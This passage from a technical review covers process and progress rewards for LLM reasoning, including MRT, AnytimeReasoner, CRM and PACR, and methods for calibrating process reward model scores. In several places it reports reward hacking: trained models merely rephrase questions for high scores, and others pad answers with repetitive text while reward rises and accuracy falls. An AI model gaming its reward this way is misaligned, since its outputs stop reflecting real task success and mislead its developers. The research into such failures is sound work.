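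The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because a good step doesn't help a prover that can solve the problem from any starting point or one that always fails. One convenient kind of prover samples $K$ solutions from the base model and picks the best. If selection is perfect, it succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$, where $Q$ is the base model's chance of solving the problem. The table shows how much the same step is worth under three such provers.

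| Base model's chance, before → after the step | Gain at $K=1$ | Gain at $K=4$ | Gain at $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The best prover depends on how hard the problem is for the model. In tests of beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prover with $K=4$ worked better than one with $K=2$ or $K=32$.

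The prover's gains also cancel along a trace, so they would have no effect if each step got credit for all later gains. They have an effect because each step gets credit only for its own gain. This deliberately biases training towards steps that help the prover, in the hope that they will eventually help the model too. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's gains vary more across the model's possible steps, and smaller when the steps that help the prover differ from those that help the model.

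In reinforcement learning on the MATH problems, adding process rewards made Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters more than 7 percentage points more accurate than outcome rewards alone did. The models also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the training samples. A 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice even for the 9-billion-parameter model.

Progress rewards also helped with repeated sampling. After training with outcome rewards, the model was less likely to find a right answer in 64 or more samples than it was before reinforcement learning, a loss of variety that other RLVR studies have also found. With progress rewards, the chance stayed higher at every sample size up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a useful step can earn credit even when the solution fails.

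One variant failed because it rewarded steps with a strong prover's probability of success, rather than the change in that probability. The trained models only rephrased the question, and each rephrasing earned a high score because a strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem.

These models wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions, not the long traces of later reasoning models. The results are good evidence that progress rewards improve exploration, but they don't establish that a model will use 10,000 tokens better than 5,000.

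### Regret over the token budget

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, split reasoning traces from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 into blocks at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They then cut each trace off after some number of blocks and made the model answer. In traces with 6 to 10 blocks, accuracy rose steadily with more blocks. In traces with 41 to 45 blocks, it often failed to rise and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several quick answers was more accurate for the same amount of computation.

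Their measure of wasted computation is cumulative regret. After each block $j$, it compares $J_j$, the accuracy if the model had to answer now, with $J_j^*$, the best accuracy possible with that many blocks, and adds up the shortfalls:

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\bigl(J_j^*-J_j\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Suppose two traces start from an accuracy of 0.2. One reaches 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after its three blocks, and the other reaches 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. If perfect accuracy were possible after each block, their regrets would be 1.2 and 0.4. The second trace is better for a user who might stop early.

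Nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so training can't minimise regret directly. Instead, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) adds a bonus for the progress each block makes. This bonus is an imperfect substitute because both traces in the example make the same total progress, 0.7, so it doesn't favour the faster one.

The reinforcement learning version creates the bonus indirectly. It cuts a trace after a random number of blocks and samples a group of continuations from that point. Half of them answer at once and the other half keep reasoning. Each continuation earns the usual reward if its answer is correct, and the algorithm normalises the rewards across the whole group, which teaches the model when more computation is worthwhile. For example, if answering at once succeeds a quarter of the time and further reasoning succeeds three quarters of the time, the group mean is 0.5 and training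 favours further reasoning. It favours stopping if the rates are reversed.

| Average accuracy on five mathematics sets | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| MRT | 55.9% | 47.1% |

The abstract describes MRT's advantage as a "2-3x relative gain in performance". This is the ratio of MRT's improvement over the starting model to the other method's. MRT gained 1.4 points against 0.5 in one comparison and 2.2 against 1.1 in another, so its accuracy was about one point higher, on models that had already learned to reason.

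The savings in computation are more impressive. Qu and colleagues report that GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy. An explicit penalty on length also shortened the answers, but it cut DeepScaleR's accuracy to 50.8%. MRT's regret also stayed lowest when the researchers forced models to reason for up to twice the 16,384 tokens allowed in training. However, MRT uses more computation during training, and the researchers didn't equalise total training computation when they compared it with GRPO.

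### Rewards at cut-off points

AnytimeReasoner, from Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, makes early success part of the objective. It cuts each trace $z$ at fixed token budgets $b_1,\dots,b_m$, asks for an answer at each cut and maximises a weighted average of the accuracies:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_j\,r(z_{\le b_j})\Bigr].$$

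In the experiments, traces were cut at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and four short answers were sampled at each cut. If the cuts are weighted equally, a trace that yields the right answer from 2,000 tokens onwards earns 1, and one that yields it only at 8,000 earns 0.25. An outcome reward would give both traces the same reward, so this method changes which traces are best as well as redistributing credit.

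Each token gets credit only for the cuts that come after it. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, a prediction of that credit from information available before the token. GRPO would use the group's average. Budget Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) mixes the average with the trace's own scores at earlier cuts:

$$V=\frac{j-1}{m}V_1+\frac{m-j+1}{m}V_2,$$

where $j$ is the next cut, $V_1$ comes from the trace's earlier scores and $V_2$ is the group average. Before the first cut only the group average counts. In the last of four stretches it has a weight of one quarter, because by then the trace's own record predicts its result better. If a trace had already found the right answer, the tokens that follow earn little extra credit.

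As a third change, Qi and colleagues train the model to write good final answers from reasoning cut off at every budget, separately from training the reasoning itself. A model that has only answered after finishing its reasoning may do badly when interrupted.

The AnytimeReasoner team trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model as Qu's team on 40,315 problems, using less than 10% more computation than GRPO. AnytimeReasoner was more accurate at all budgets, including the full 8,000 tokens. But it also beat GRPO when only answers at the full budget were rewarded, so much of the advantage must come from the better baseline and the answer training. Another ablation kept GRPO's baseline and answer training and added only the rewards at earlier cutoffs. This also improved accuracy and shortened traces, so the earlier rewards contribute too. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain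 across budgets was at most about 5 points, and final accuracy was noisy but usually better than GRPO's.

Qi and colleagues criticise MRT for rewarding only the next block's progress and for relying on blocks whose boundaries are ambiguous. They report that their method scored 32.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.3% for MRT. This is weak evidence that their reward is better, because MRT was trained on 4,000 problems, a tenth as many as their method.

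### The case against reward models in training

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave three reasons for leaving them out. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is also hard to judge, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, preventing a model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking) requires retraining the reward model, which takes substantial resources. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search.

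These objections apply much less to MRT and AnytimeReasoner than to Setlur's verifier. AnytimeReasoner cuts the reasoning by token count, so it needs no definition of a step. Both methods score a prefix by sampling answers and checking them with a program, so the model has no learned scorer to exploit, but this requires problems with checkable answers.

Researchers have also worked on the first two objections. According to Zheng and colleagues, AdaptiveStep divides a trace based on the model's confidence, and FOVER uses formal verification tools to accurately label errors in individual steps.

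The most direct reply to the third objection is Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. Their reward model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$, given that it was still on track before. The probability of being on track after $t$ steps is then

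$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr),$$

and the reward for each step is $r_t=\log(1-h(t))$. If the estimates for three steps are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.6, the solution has a 0.37 chance of being right, and the rewards are −0.05, −0.02 and −0.92. They sum to the logarithm of 0.37, so the step rewards always agree with the model's estimate for the whole solution.

In experiments by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, models trained with an ordinary PRM quickly learned to write long, repetitive text, and their reward kept rising while accuracy fell. CRM's reward didn't lead to this. The researchers credit the link between steps and outcome, but the sign of the reward may explain part of it. When every plausible step gets a positive score, a model can increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps, whereas under CRM an extra step at best leaves the reward unchanged.

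The next table shows average accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, calculated from the six published test results. PURE is an earlier method that values a solution by the worst of its remaining steps. The last column excludes the two small AIME sets.

| Reward in training | All six tests | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | 49.5% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 56.2% |
| Checked answers | 43.7% | 53.8% |
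| PURE and checked answers | 46.7% | 58.4% |
| CRM and checked answers | 49.7% | 59.5% |

CRM clearly outperformed an ordinary PRM and did at least as well as rewards based on checked answers. Without the AIME sets, though, its advantage over checked answers halves and its lead over PURE shrinks to about one point.

CRM uses a well-known result on reward shaping: adding differences of any function of the partial solution to a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. This result offers limited protection when CRM is the only reward. Without a checked outcome, the best behaviour is whatever makes the reward model's final estimate highest, even if the answer is wrong. The definition of an irrecoverable error is also restrictive. Because $S(t)$ can only fall, the model can't represent a trace whose chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

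CRM still depends on labels. When it was trained without any data marking where solutions first went wrong, using it to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem gave 38.2% accuracy, worse than a majority vote (44.8%). Training with a tenth of the data raised accuracy to 47.6%, and using all of it raised accuracy to 56.6%. CRM therefore weakens the argument from reward hacking, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't resolve DeepSeek's concern about obtaining step labels.

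### Confidence as the reward

A calibration reward favours low confidence when an answer is wrong. Some methods instead use confidence as a process reward, favouring reasoning that raises it. The effect depends on which answer the confidence refers to.

In *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), confidence means the probability the model gives to the known correct answer. After each reasoning step, the algorithm appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and computes the log-probability of that answer. The step's reward is the increase in log-probability. A step that raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.5 gets a reward of 2.3, and one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 gets 0.6. The method requires no extra sampling because the answer is already known.

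One version rewards the share of steps with a positive gain. The other worked better. It adds each step's gain to a discounted sum of later gains, rescales the total to between 0 and 1 within the group, and adds the result to the outcome advantage, so this term never penalises a step. A variant with penalties learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy.

Yoon and colleagues prove that the expected gain in confidence can't be negative, but only for steps sampled by a model that has already seen the correct answer. Under the same assumptions, when the model hasn't seen the answer, the answer's probability stays the same on average, so its average logarithm falls slightly. Rising confidence is therefore a sign of good reasoning in hindsight, but it shouldn't be expected in every trace.

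The better version raised average accuracy on five mathematics sets from 41.7% to 44.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 49.6% to 52.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the larger model's gain comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, a difference of four problems. Its average gain on the other four sets is 0.4 points.

A successor, *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), adapts the reward to questions about images. Most steps in such traces are textual reasoning and dominate the rescaling of rewards, so PDCR rescales the rewards for image-dependent steps separately. It identifies these steps by comparing each step's probability given the real image with its probability given a blank one. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% accuracy over seven benchmarks with GRPO, 52.2% with PACR and 52.9% with PDCR. Dividing the steps at random gave 52.3%,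 so separating them by image dependence seems to help, though the differences are small. PACR used about 1.5 times as much computation per training step as GRPO, but both confidence rewards led to shorter traces.

Both papers evaluate accuracy rather than calibration, so the effect on calibration has to be inferred. It could be positive, because the log-probability of the correct answer is a logarithmic score, which is much lower for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The reward therefore discourages reasoning that makes the model certain of a wrong answer. But the rescaling and the added outcome reward weaken this incentive, and the method does not train the confidence that a model states.

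Other methods reward the model's own certainty, or agreement with its most frequent answer, without labels. Yoon and colleagues mention several as related work but don't test them. These methods will probably worsen calibration, because they reward certainty equally whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is correct on 70% of questions, and on average 60% of its samples agree with that answer. Rewarding agreement pushes all the samples towards that answer. Accuracy rises to 70%, but confidence measured by agreement rises to 1 on every question, so the ECE is 0.30.

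## Can the scores of process reward models be read as probabilities?

A process reward model (PRM) can choose well among several solutions even if all its scores are too high, as long as it ranks the solutions correctly. Deciding how many more solutions to sample, or when to give up, requires accurate probabilities, and uncorrected scores usually overstate the chance of success. Correcting the scores helps, but mostly for problems and models similar to those used to fit the correction.

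### Where the labels come from

PRMs learn from labelled steps, and researchers get the labels in two main ways. One is to ask people. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that give the position of the first wrong step, since it can be unclear what "correct" means after a mistake. The other is to sample continuations from each prefix and use the share that reach the right answer.

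A PRM trained on human labels predicts whether steps are correct, not how likely the solution is to succeed. Sampled continuations measure the chance of success, but only for the model that wrote them. Suppose a strong model succeeds 8 times in 10 from some prefix, and a weak model 3 times in 10. A PRM trained on the strong model's continuations should score the prefix 0.8, which overstates the weak model's chance by 0.5. Mixing both models' continuations equally would give 0.55, which is wrong by 0.25 for each. The PRM's input contains only the problem and the steps so far, so its score can't account for which model will continue, except where the style of the steps reveals this.

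Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score $r$ accordingly. If $q_1$ is the success probability of the model that produced the labels and $q_2$ that of the model being scored, then

$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

If the PRM scores the example prefix 0.85, its error for the weak model is 0.55. Of this, 0.05 is error in estimating the strong model's success rate, and 0.5 is the difference between the two models' success rates. Sampling more continuations from the strong model can reduce only the 0.05.

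### How large the overestimation is

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open PRM, with the measured success rates of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and then continued eight times from every prefix of every solution. The success rate for a prefix is the share of its continuations that succeeded. The researchers then corrected the PRM using 500 training questions from MATH and repeated the comparison. The last column shows how often each model solves an AIME problem in one attempt.

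| Model being scored | ECE on MATH-500 | ECE on AIME 2024–25 | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 8.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 7.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 14.1% |

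On AIME, nearly all the squared error came from scores that were too high. Park and colleagues describe the problem as worse for weaker models, and on MATH-500 the PRM's error was indeed larger for the smaller Llama and Qwen models than for their larger versions. But on AIME, the error was smallest for the weakest model and largest for the most accurate one. Perhaps the distilled models' failed attempts look convincing, while a 1-billion-parameter model's mistakes are easy to spot.

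### Correcting the scores

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. A constant above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 but never past it, so temperature scaling can lower a score of 0.9 to 0.6 but not to 0.3.

Two other standard methods, isotonic regression and histogram binning, replace each score with the success rate observed at similar scores. They can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, but they give all prefixes with the same score the same replacement. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of 0.7 on MATH and 0.1 on AIME, no single replacement is right for both. Park and colleagues found that such methods often helped with weak models, which the PRM overrated fairly uniformly, but did badly on AIME when fitted on MATH.

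Their own method fine-tunes the PRM, so the correction can depend on the problem and the reasoning. They replaced its single output with three, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For the quantile $\beta$, a score $r$ and an observed success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,r-\tilde p).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the loss penalizes a score that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The best score is therefore about the 10th percentile of the success rates. Suppose that, among prefixes the PRM cannot distinguish, half have a success rate of 0.1 and half have a success rate of 0.5. An ordinary PRM would learn to predict the average, 0.3, but the 10% output would learn to predict 0.1.

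The ECEs in the table after correction use the 50% output. The ECE on AIME improves strikingly even though the correction used no AIME problems, but scoring every AIME prefix 0 would have done almost as well. The ECE would then equal the average success rate, which should be close to the accuracy in the last column. For five of the six models, that is about as low as the corrected ECE, or lower. The corrected PRM evidently gives AIME problems the low scores that hard problems should get, but its ECE doesn't establish that it scores promising attempts higher than hopeless ones.

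### How many samples to draw

Park and colleagues use the corrected scores for instance-adaptive scaling, which draws more samples for harder questions. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $n$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a probability of at least $C$ that one or more succeed, we need $(1-p)^n\le 1-C$. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because $\log(1-p)$ is negative, gives

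$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C=0.99$ and $p=0.3$, the formula gives 12.9, so 13 samples are enough. If a PRM estimates $p$ as 0.6 when it is really 0.3, the formula gives 5.03, which rounds up to 6. The probability that none of the six samples is correct is $0.7^6=0.12$, compared with about 0.01 for 13 samples. Even 13 samples don't guarantee 99% accuracy, because the PRM still has to select a correct one.

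Using an average for $p$ also leads to too few samples. In the earlier example, where the success rate is 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, at least one of 13 samples succeeds only 87% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10% quantile in the formula instead.

For best-of-N, the PRM scores the question before any solution exists, the formula sets the number of samples up to a maximum of 64, and the original PRM picks the answer. Standard beam search keeps eight prefixes and extends each in eight ways. One adaptive version varies the number of extensions, and another varies the number of prefixes kept. In the first version, if the lowest-scoring of the eight prefixes has a score of 0.3, the formula gives 13 samples in total, so two extensions per prefix are enough. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the number of samples the adaptive method used as a share of the standard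 method's. Its beam search results are for the version that varies the number of extensions.

| Model | Best-of-64, fixed → adaptive | Samples used | Beam search, fixed → adaptive | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% → 46.2% | 64% | 53.6% → 53.2% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% → 62.2% | 36% | 66.4% → 67.4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.6% → 75.4% | 25% | 80.6% → 81.0% | 60% |
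| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.4% → 83.7% | 23% | 86.8% → 85.6% | 58% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.4% → 80.4% | 34% | 70.2% → 85.4% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.4% → 85.7% | 31% | 82.8% → 87.4% | 37% |

In best-of-N, the adaptive method used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Uncorrected PRM scores overestimated the chance of success so much that the formula allocated only about one sample per question, and accuracy was no better than with a single answer.

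A smaller fixed number of samples would also save computation, so the comparison with best-of-64 overstates the method's advantage. Park and colleagues say they aim to avoid choosing one number of samples for all questions, not to beat existing methods. Their method used about four times as many samples on the hardest MATH-500 questions as on the easiest.

The distilled models probably gained so much in beam search because the baseline, fixed beam search, was weak. It raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B to only 70.2%, from 67.3% with a single attempt. Each setting also had only one run.

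On AIME, adaptive best-of-N still used 91% to 100% of the samples. Noisy labels may be part of the reason. If a prefix has a true success rate of 0.25, all eight of its continuations fail 10% of the time, so the 10% quantile of its labels is 0 even when the true success rate is known exactly. The formula then gives the maximum of 64 samples, although 17 would be enough.

Correcting the scores also doesn't always improve results. With Math-Shepherd, an older PRM whose labels come from sampled continuations, the uncorrected scores already led to about five samples per question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 84.4% accuracy with these scores, compared with 83.5% with corrected scores and slightly more samples. Selecting answers with a third PRM, ReasonEval, worked so poorly that best-of-64 often did worse than a single attempt, a problem that better probabilities can't fix.

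### A full distribution of success rates

Quantile regression can only give the quantiles chosen in training, and its outputs can be inconsistent, with the 60% quantile below the 50% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible overall. For single numbers, this means matching them in order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution goes to the lowest tenth of the other, and so on. The paper's network learns such a mapping from PRM scores to success rates, conditioned on the PRM's hidden state. The mapping's form guarantees that higher quantiles never get lower values.

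The full distribution also allows a better rule for choosing the number of samples. The rule averages the chance of at least one success over the whole distribution, instead of using one cautious value of $p$. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the rule gives 38 samples, compared with 44 for the cautious value of 0.1 and 13 for the average of 0.3.

The next table gives the ECE for three PRMs, averaged over the same six language models. The MATH figures include questions used to fit the corrections, so the AIME rows are the better test.

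| PRM and test | Uncorrected | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, MATH | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen PRM, AIME | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ReasonEval, MATH | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| ReasonEval, AIME | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Math-Shepherd, MATH | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Math-Shepherd, AIME | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Optimal transport had a lower average error than quantile regression in every row, but the quantile regression here is simplified to a single linear layer on the PRM's hidden states. The two papers' results can't be ranked against each other, because even the uncorrected scores differ. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, their ECE is 0.77 here and 0.51 in Park's paper. An ECE of 0.32 is still very high for problems that the six models solve 7% of the time on average.

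Both corrections worsened Math-Shepherd's calibration on AIME. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald warn that their method depends on how well the PRM ranks solutions and is sensitive to a change of problems. Math-Shepherd was also the least overconfident PRM before correction. This fits the difference between the two kinds of label, because Math-Shepherd's training labels measured success, so its scores needed less correction.

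### A score with its own reliability

The corrections so far start from a PRM that is already trained. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a PRM, BetaPRM, to output a reliability estimate with each score. The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded. These counts are noisy because different success rates can produce the same count. The probability of 12 successes is 23% if the true rate is 0.75, but still 10% if it is 0.6.

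BetaPRM therefore predicts a Beta distribution over success rates, with a mean $\mu$ as the score and a concentration $\kappa$ as its reliability. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A score of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.10 when $\kappa=20$ and 0.26 when $\kappa=2$. Training maximises the probability of the observed counts under this distribution. For a fixed number of continuations, the usual cross-entropy loss is the same as the binomial log-likelihood of the count, apart from constants, although Li and colleagues describe it as fitting a noisy ratio as if it were exact. The novelty is $\kappa$, which captures how much success rates vary among prefixes that the PRM can't distinguish.

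On four sets of mathematics problems with images, choosing among 16 solutions with BetaPRM was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than with a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. The researchers also used $\sigma$ to reduce computation. Their procedure samples solutions in batches and stops when the best solution's lower confidence bound exceeds the upper bound of every other solution. Otherwise, it cuts off another strong solution at a doubtful step and generates a new continuation from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The same procedure was less accurate in every test when guided by a standard PRM, with an uncertainty computed from its score alone.

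These results show that $\kappa$ is useful for choosing solutions, but not that $\mu$ is a calibrated probability. Qiao and colleagues later measured BetaPRM's calibration and found it slightly worse than a standard PRM's, although BetaPRM still chose better solutions. BetaPRM's labels are also specific to the model that produced them, so a score with a high $\kappa$ can be badly wrong for another model.

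### Two kinds of uncertainty

Qiao and colleagues try to address both parts of the error in their equation. To reduce the PRM's own error, their BayesianPRM uses 20 output heads, each with a fixed random component that keeps their predictions from becoming identical. A small network learns from separate data how to weight the heads for each prefix. To counter the mismatch between models, a second step multiplies the weight of each head with score $r_m$ by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$, which favours low scores. If two heads with equal initial weights give 0.8 and 0.7, this step lowers the combined score from 0.75 to about 0.71.

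The second step is more a hedge than a correction, since it uses no information about the model being scored. In the example of the strong and weak models, all 20 heads would learn from the strong model's continuations. The combined score can never fall below the lowest head's score, so if all 20 heads gave 0.8, it would stay at 0.8 however weak the weak model was.

It still worked well in the experiments. The training labels came from InternVL2.5 models, and the model being scored was the newer InternVL3-8B. In a second comparison, the researchers held back a fifth of the data and relabelled it with InternVL3-8B's own continuations. The table shows averages over four image-based benchmarks.

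| PRM | Labels from the scored model? | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | no | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | no | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | no | 0.186 | 56.5% |
| Temperature scaling | yes | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Quantile regression | yes | 0.187 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | yes | 0.126 | 56.8% |

BayesianPRM had the lowest ECE in both comparisons. Without labels from the scored model, its ECE matched that of quantile regression with those labels. Adding the labels reduced BayesianPRM's ECE by another 0.06, nearly as much as it had improved on a standard PRM without them. The effect on accuracy was much smaller, as we would expect if choosing solutions depends mainly on how they are ranked. Qiao and colleagues left out optimal transport because its code was not public.

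### New tasks, new models and models in training

Evidence is mixed on whether corrections still work when the task changes. Quantile regression fitted on MATH reduced the Qwen PRM's error on AIME in both papers that tested it, but the simplified version increased Math-Shepherd's error. MATH and AIME are both competition mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about programming or agents. Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for their choice of sample size, but it assumes that new questions are statistically similar to the validation questions, so it doesn't cover a move from MATH to AIME.

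Quantile regression and optimal transport need new labels for each new model, because both fit the correction to one model's success rates. With Park's procedure and solutions of 20 steps, that means 500 questions × 8 solutions × 20 prefixes × 8 continuations, or 640,000 continuations. BayesianPRM can work without these labels. When Qiao and colleagues used it to score Qwen3-VL-8B instead of InternVL3-8B, with no labels from either, its ECE was 0.158, compared with 0.226 for a standard PRM. However, both scored models have 8 billion parameters. The researchers demonstrated overestimation with a 2-billion-parameter model, but they didn't report whether their method corrects it there. They also note that the right strength for the downward adjustment varies between datasets and models, and that the adjustment can't fix scores that are too low.

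A PRM's scores are likely to become too low when the model it scores is still being trained. Suppose training raises the model's chance of success from a certain prefix from 0.3 to 0.6. A PRM that was calibrated at the start now underestimates that chance by 0.3, and the formula gives 13 samples where 6 would be enough. If the PRM supplies the reward, an error that is the same for all prefixes does little harm, because GRPO compares rollouts with each other, but an error that varies between prefixes can make the reward favour the wrong steps.

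Training on the scores also creates an error in the opposite direction, because the model learns to write steps that the PRM scores too highly. Its prefixes then become less like those on which the PRM was calibrated. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a supervised PRM was prone to rapid reward hacking when used as the reward. That PRM's labels marked incorrect steps. Whether a step is incorrect doesn't depend on which model continues the solution, so a change in the model's success rates can't fully explain the hacking.

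Gadetsky and colleagues' alternative, uPRM, learns without human labels or known answers. A language model judges several solutions together, estimating how plausible it is that each step is the first error, and uPRM learns to find the most plausible position for that error. Using uPRM as a reward made reward hacking less frequent and less severe but did not eliminate it. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they report a 4% gain in accuracy over training with checked answers. They tested uPRM as a reward and as a judge of steps, but these tests don't establish that its scores are calibrated probabilities of success.

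Park's method and the three later ones were all tested on models with fixed weights. The obvious way to keep a PRM calibrated during training is to sample fresh continuations from the current model at intervals and refit the correction. Refitting would correct for changing success rates and, if the prefixes are fresh too, for new styles of reasoning. But each refit would need hundreds of thousands of continuations, which could take more compute than the training it is meant to improve. Methods that reward progress by sampling answers directly from the current model don't need refitting, because they have no learned score that can go out of date.

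## Can process rewards train calibrated confidence throughout the reasoning?

A process reward model can go out of date as the model it scores learns, and refitting it takes hundreds of thousands of continuations. Wang and colleagues avoid most of that computation with a method called reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM). They train a small probe alongside the language model, using answers of a few tokens each, and reward the language model for reasoning in which the probe can distinguish promising prefixes from unpromising ones. Confidence was better calibrated than after outcome-only training at nearly every point in the trace. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the reward and how much from a better-trained probe.

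### Forced answers, a probe and a margin

The model writes a reasoning trace as usual, and the algorithm cuts it at several preset token budgets. At each cut, the algorithm ends the reasoning and starts the answer with "If I were to give the final answer now", followed by an answer box. The model fills the box four times. These forced answers are short and leave no room for further reasoning, so they cost much less than letting the model finish the solution. With $K$ forced answers $\hat a_{b,k}$ at budget $b$ and correct answer $a^*$, the success rate of the prefix is

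$$Y_b=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_{b,k}=a^*].$$

This is the chance that the model could answer correctly now.

The probe reads the hidden state at the cut and outputs a confidence $C_b$. It learns by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-Y_b\log C_b-(1-Y_b)\log(1-C_b),$$

which is the logarithmic score and therefore proper. The probe keeps learning throughout training, and its gradients don't change the language model.

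The language model's extra reward comes from comparing cuts within one trace. The algorithm puts the cuts with a success rate of at least one half in one group and the rest in another, and subtracts the second group's average confidence from the first's:

$$R_{\text{margin}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{Y_b\ge 1/2}C_b-\operatorname*{mean}_{Y_b<1/2}C_b.$$

An empty group counts as 0. Suppose the success rates at four cuts are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average confidence is 0.7 for the last two cuts and 0.35 for the first two, so the margin is 0.35. RLCM multiplies the margin by 0.1 and adds the resulting 0.035 to the reward for the final answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

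The margin's contribution is nearly negligible in a group with both right and wrong answers. But if all six rollouts for a question are right, only the margin distinguishes them. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns small differences into full-sized advantages, as it does with RLCR's reward when every answer in a group is wrong. The weight of 0.1 cancels out in groups where every answer is right. This may help explain why accuracy and ECE on AIME 2024 stayed stable when Wang and colleagues varied the weight over a factor of ten.

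### Calibration at the end and along the way

The team trained its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from R1, for 600 steps on mathematics, with up to 8,000 tokens per answer. The table compares RLCM with GRPO and with RLCR, which rewards the confidence stated after the answer.

| Test | Accuracy, GRPO → RLCM | ECE, GRPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RLCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.1% → 89.1% | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.133 |
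| AMC | 79.8% → 78.5% | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.6% → 56.0% | 0.096 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| AIME 2024 | 47.9% → 49.2% | 0.108 | 0.243 | 0.061 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.3% → 36.0% | 0.195 | 0.321 | 0.123 |
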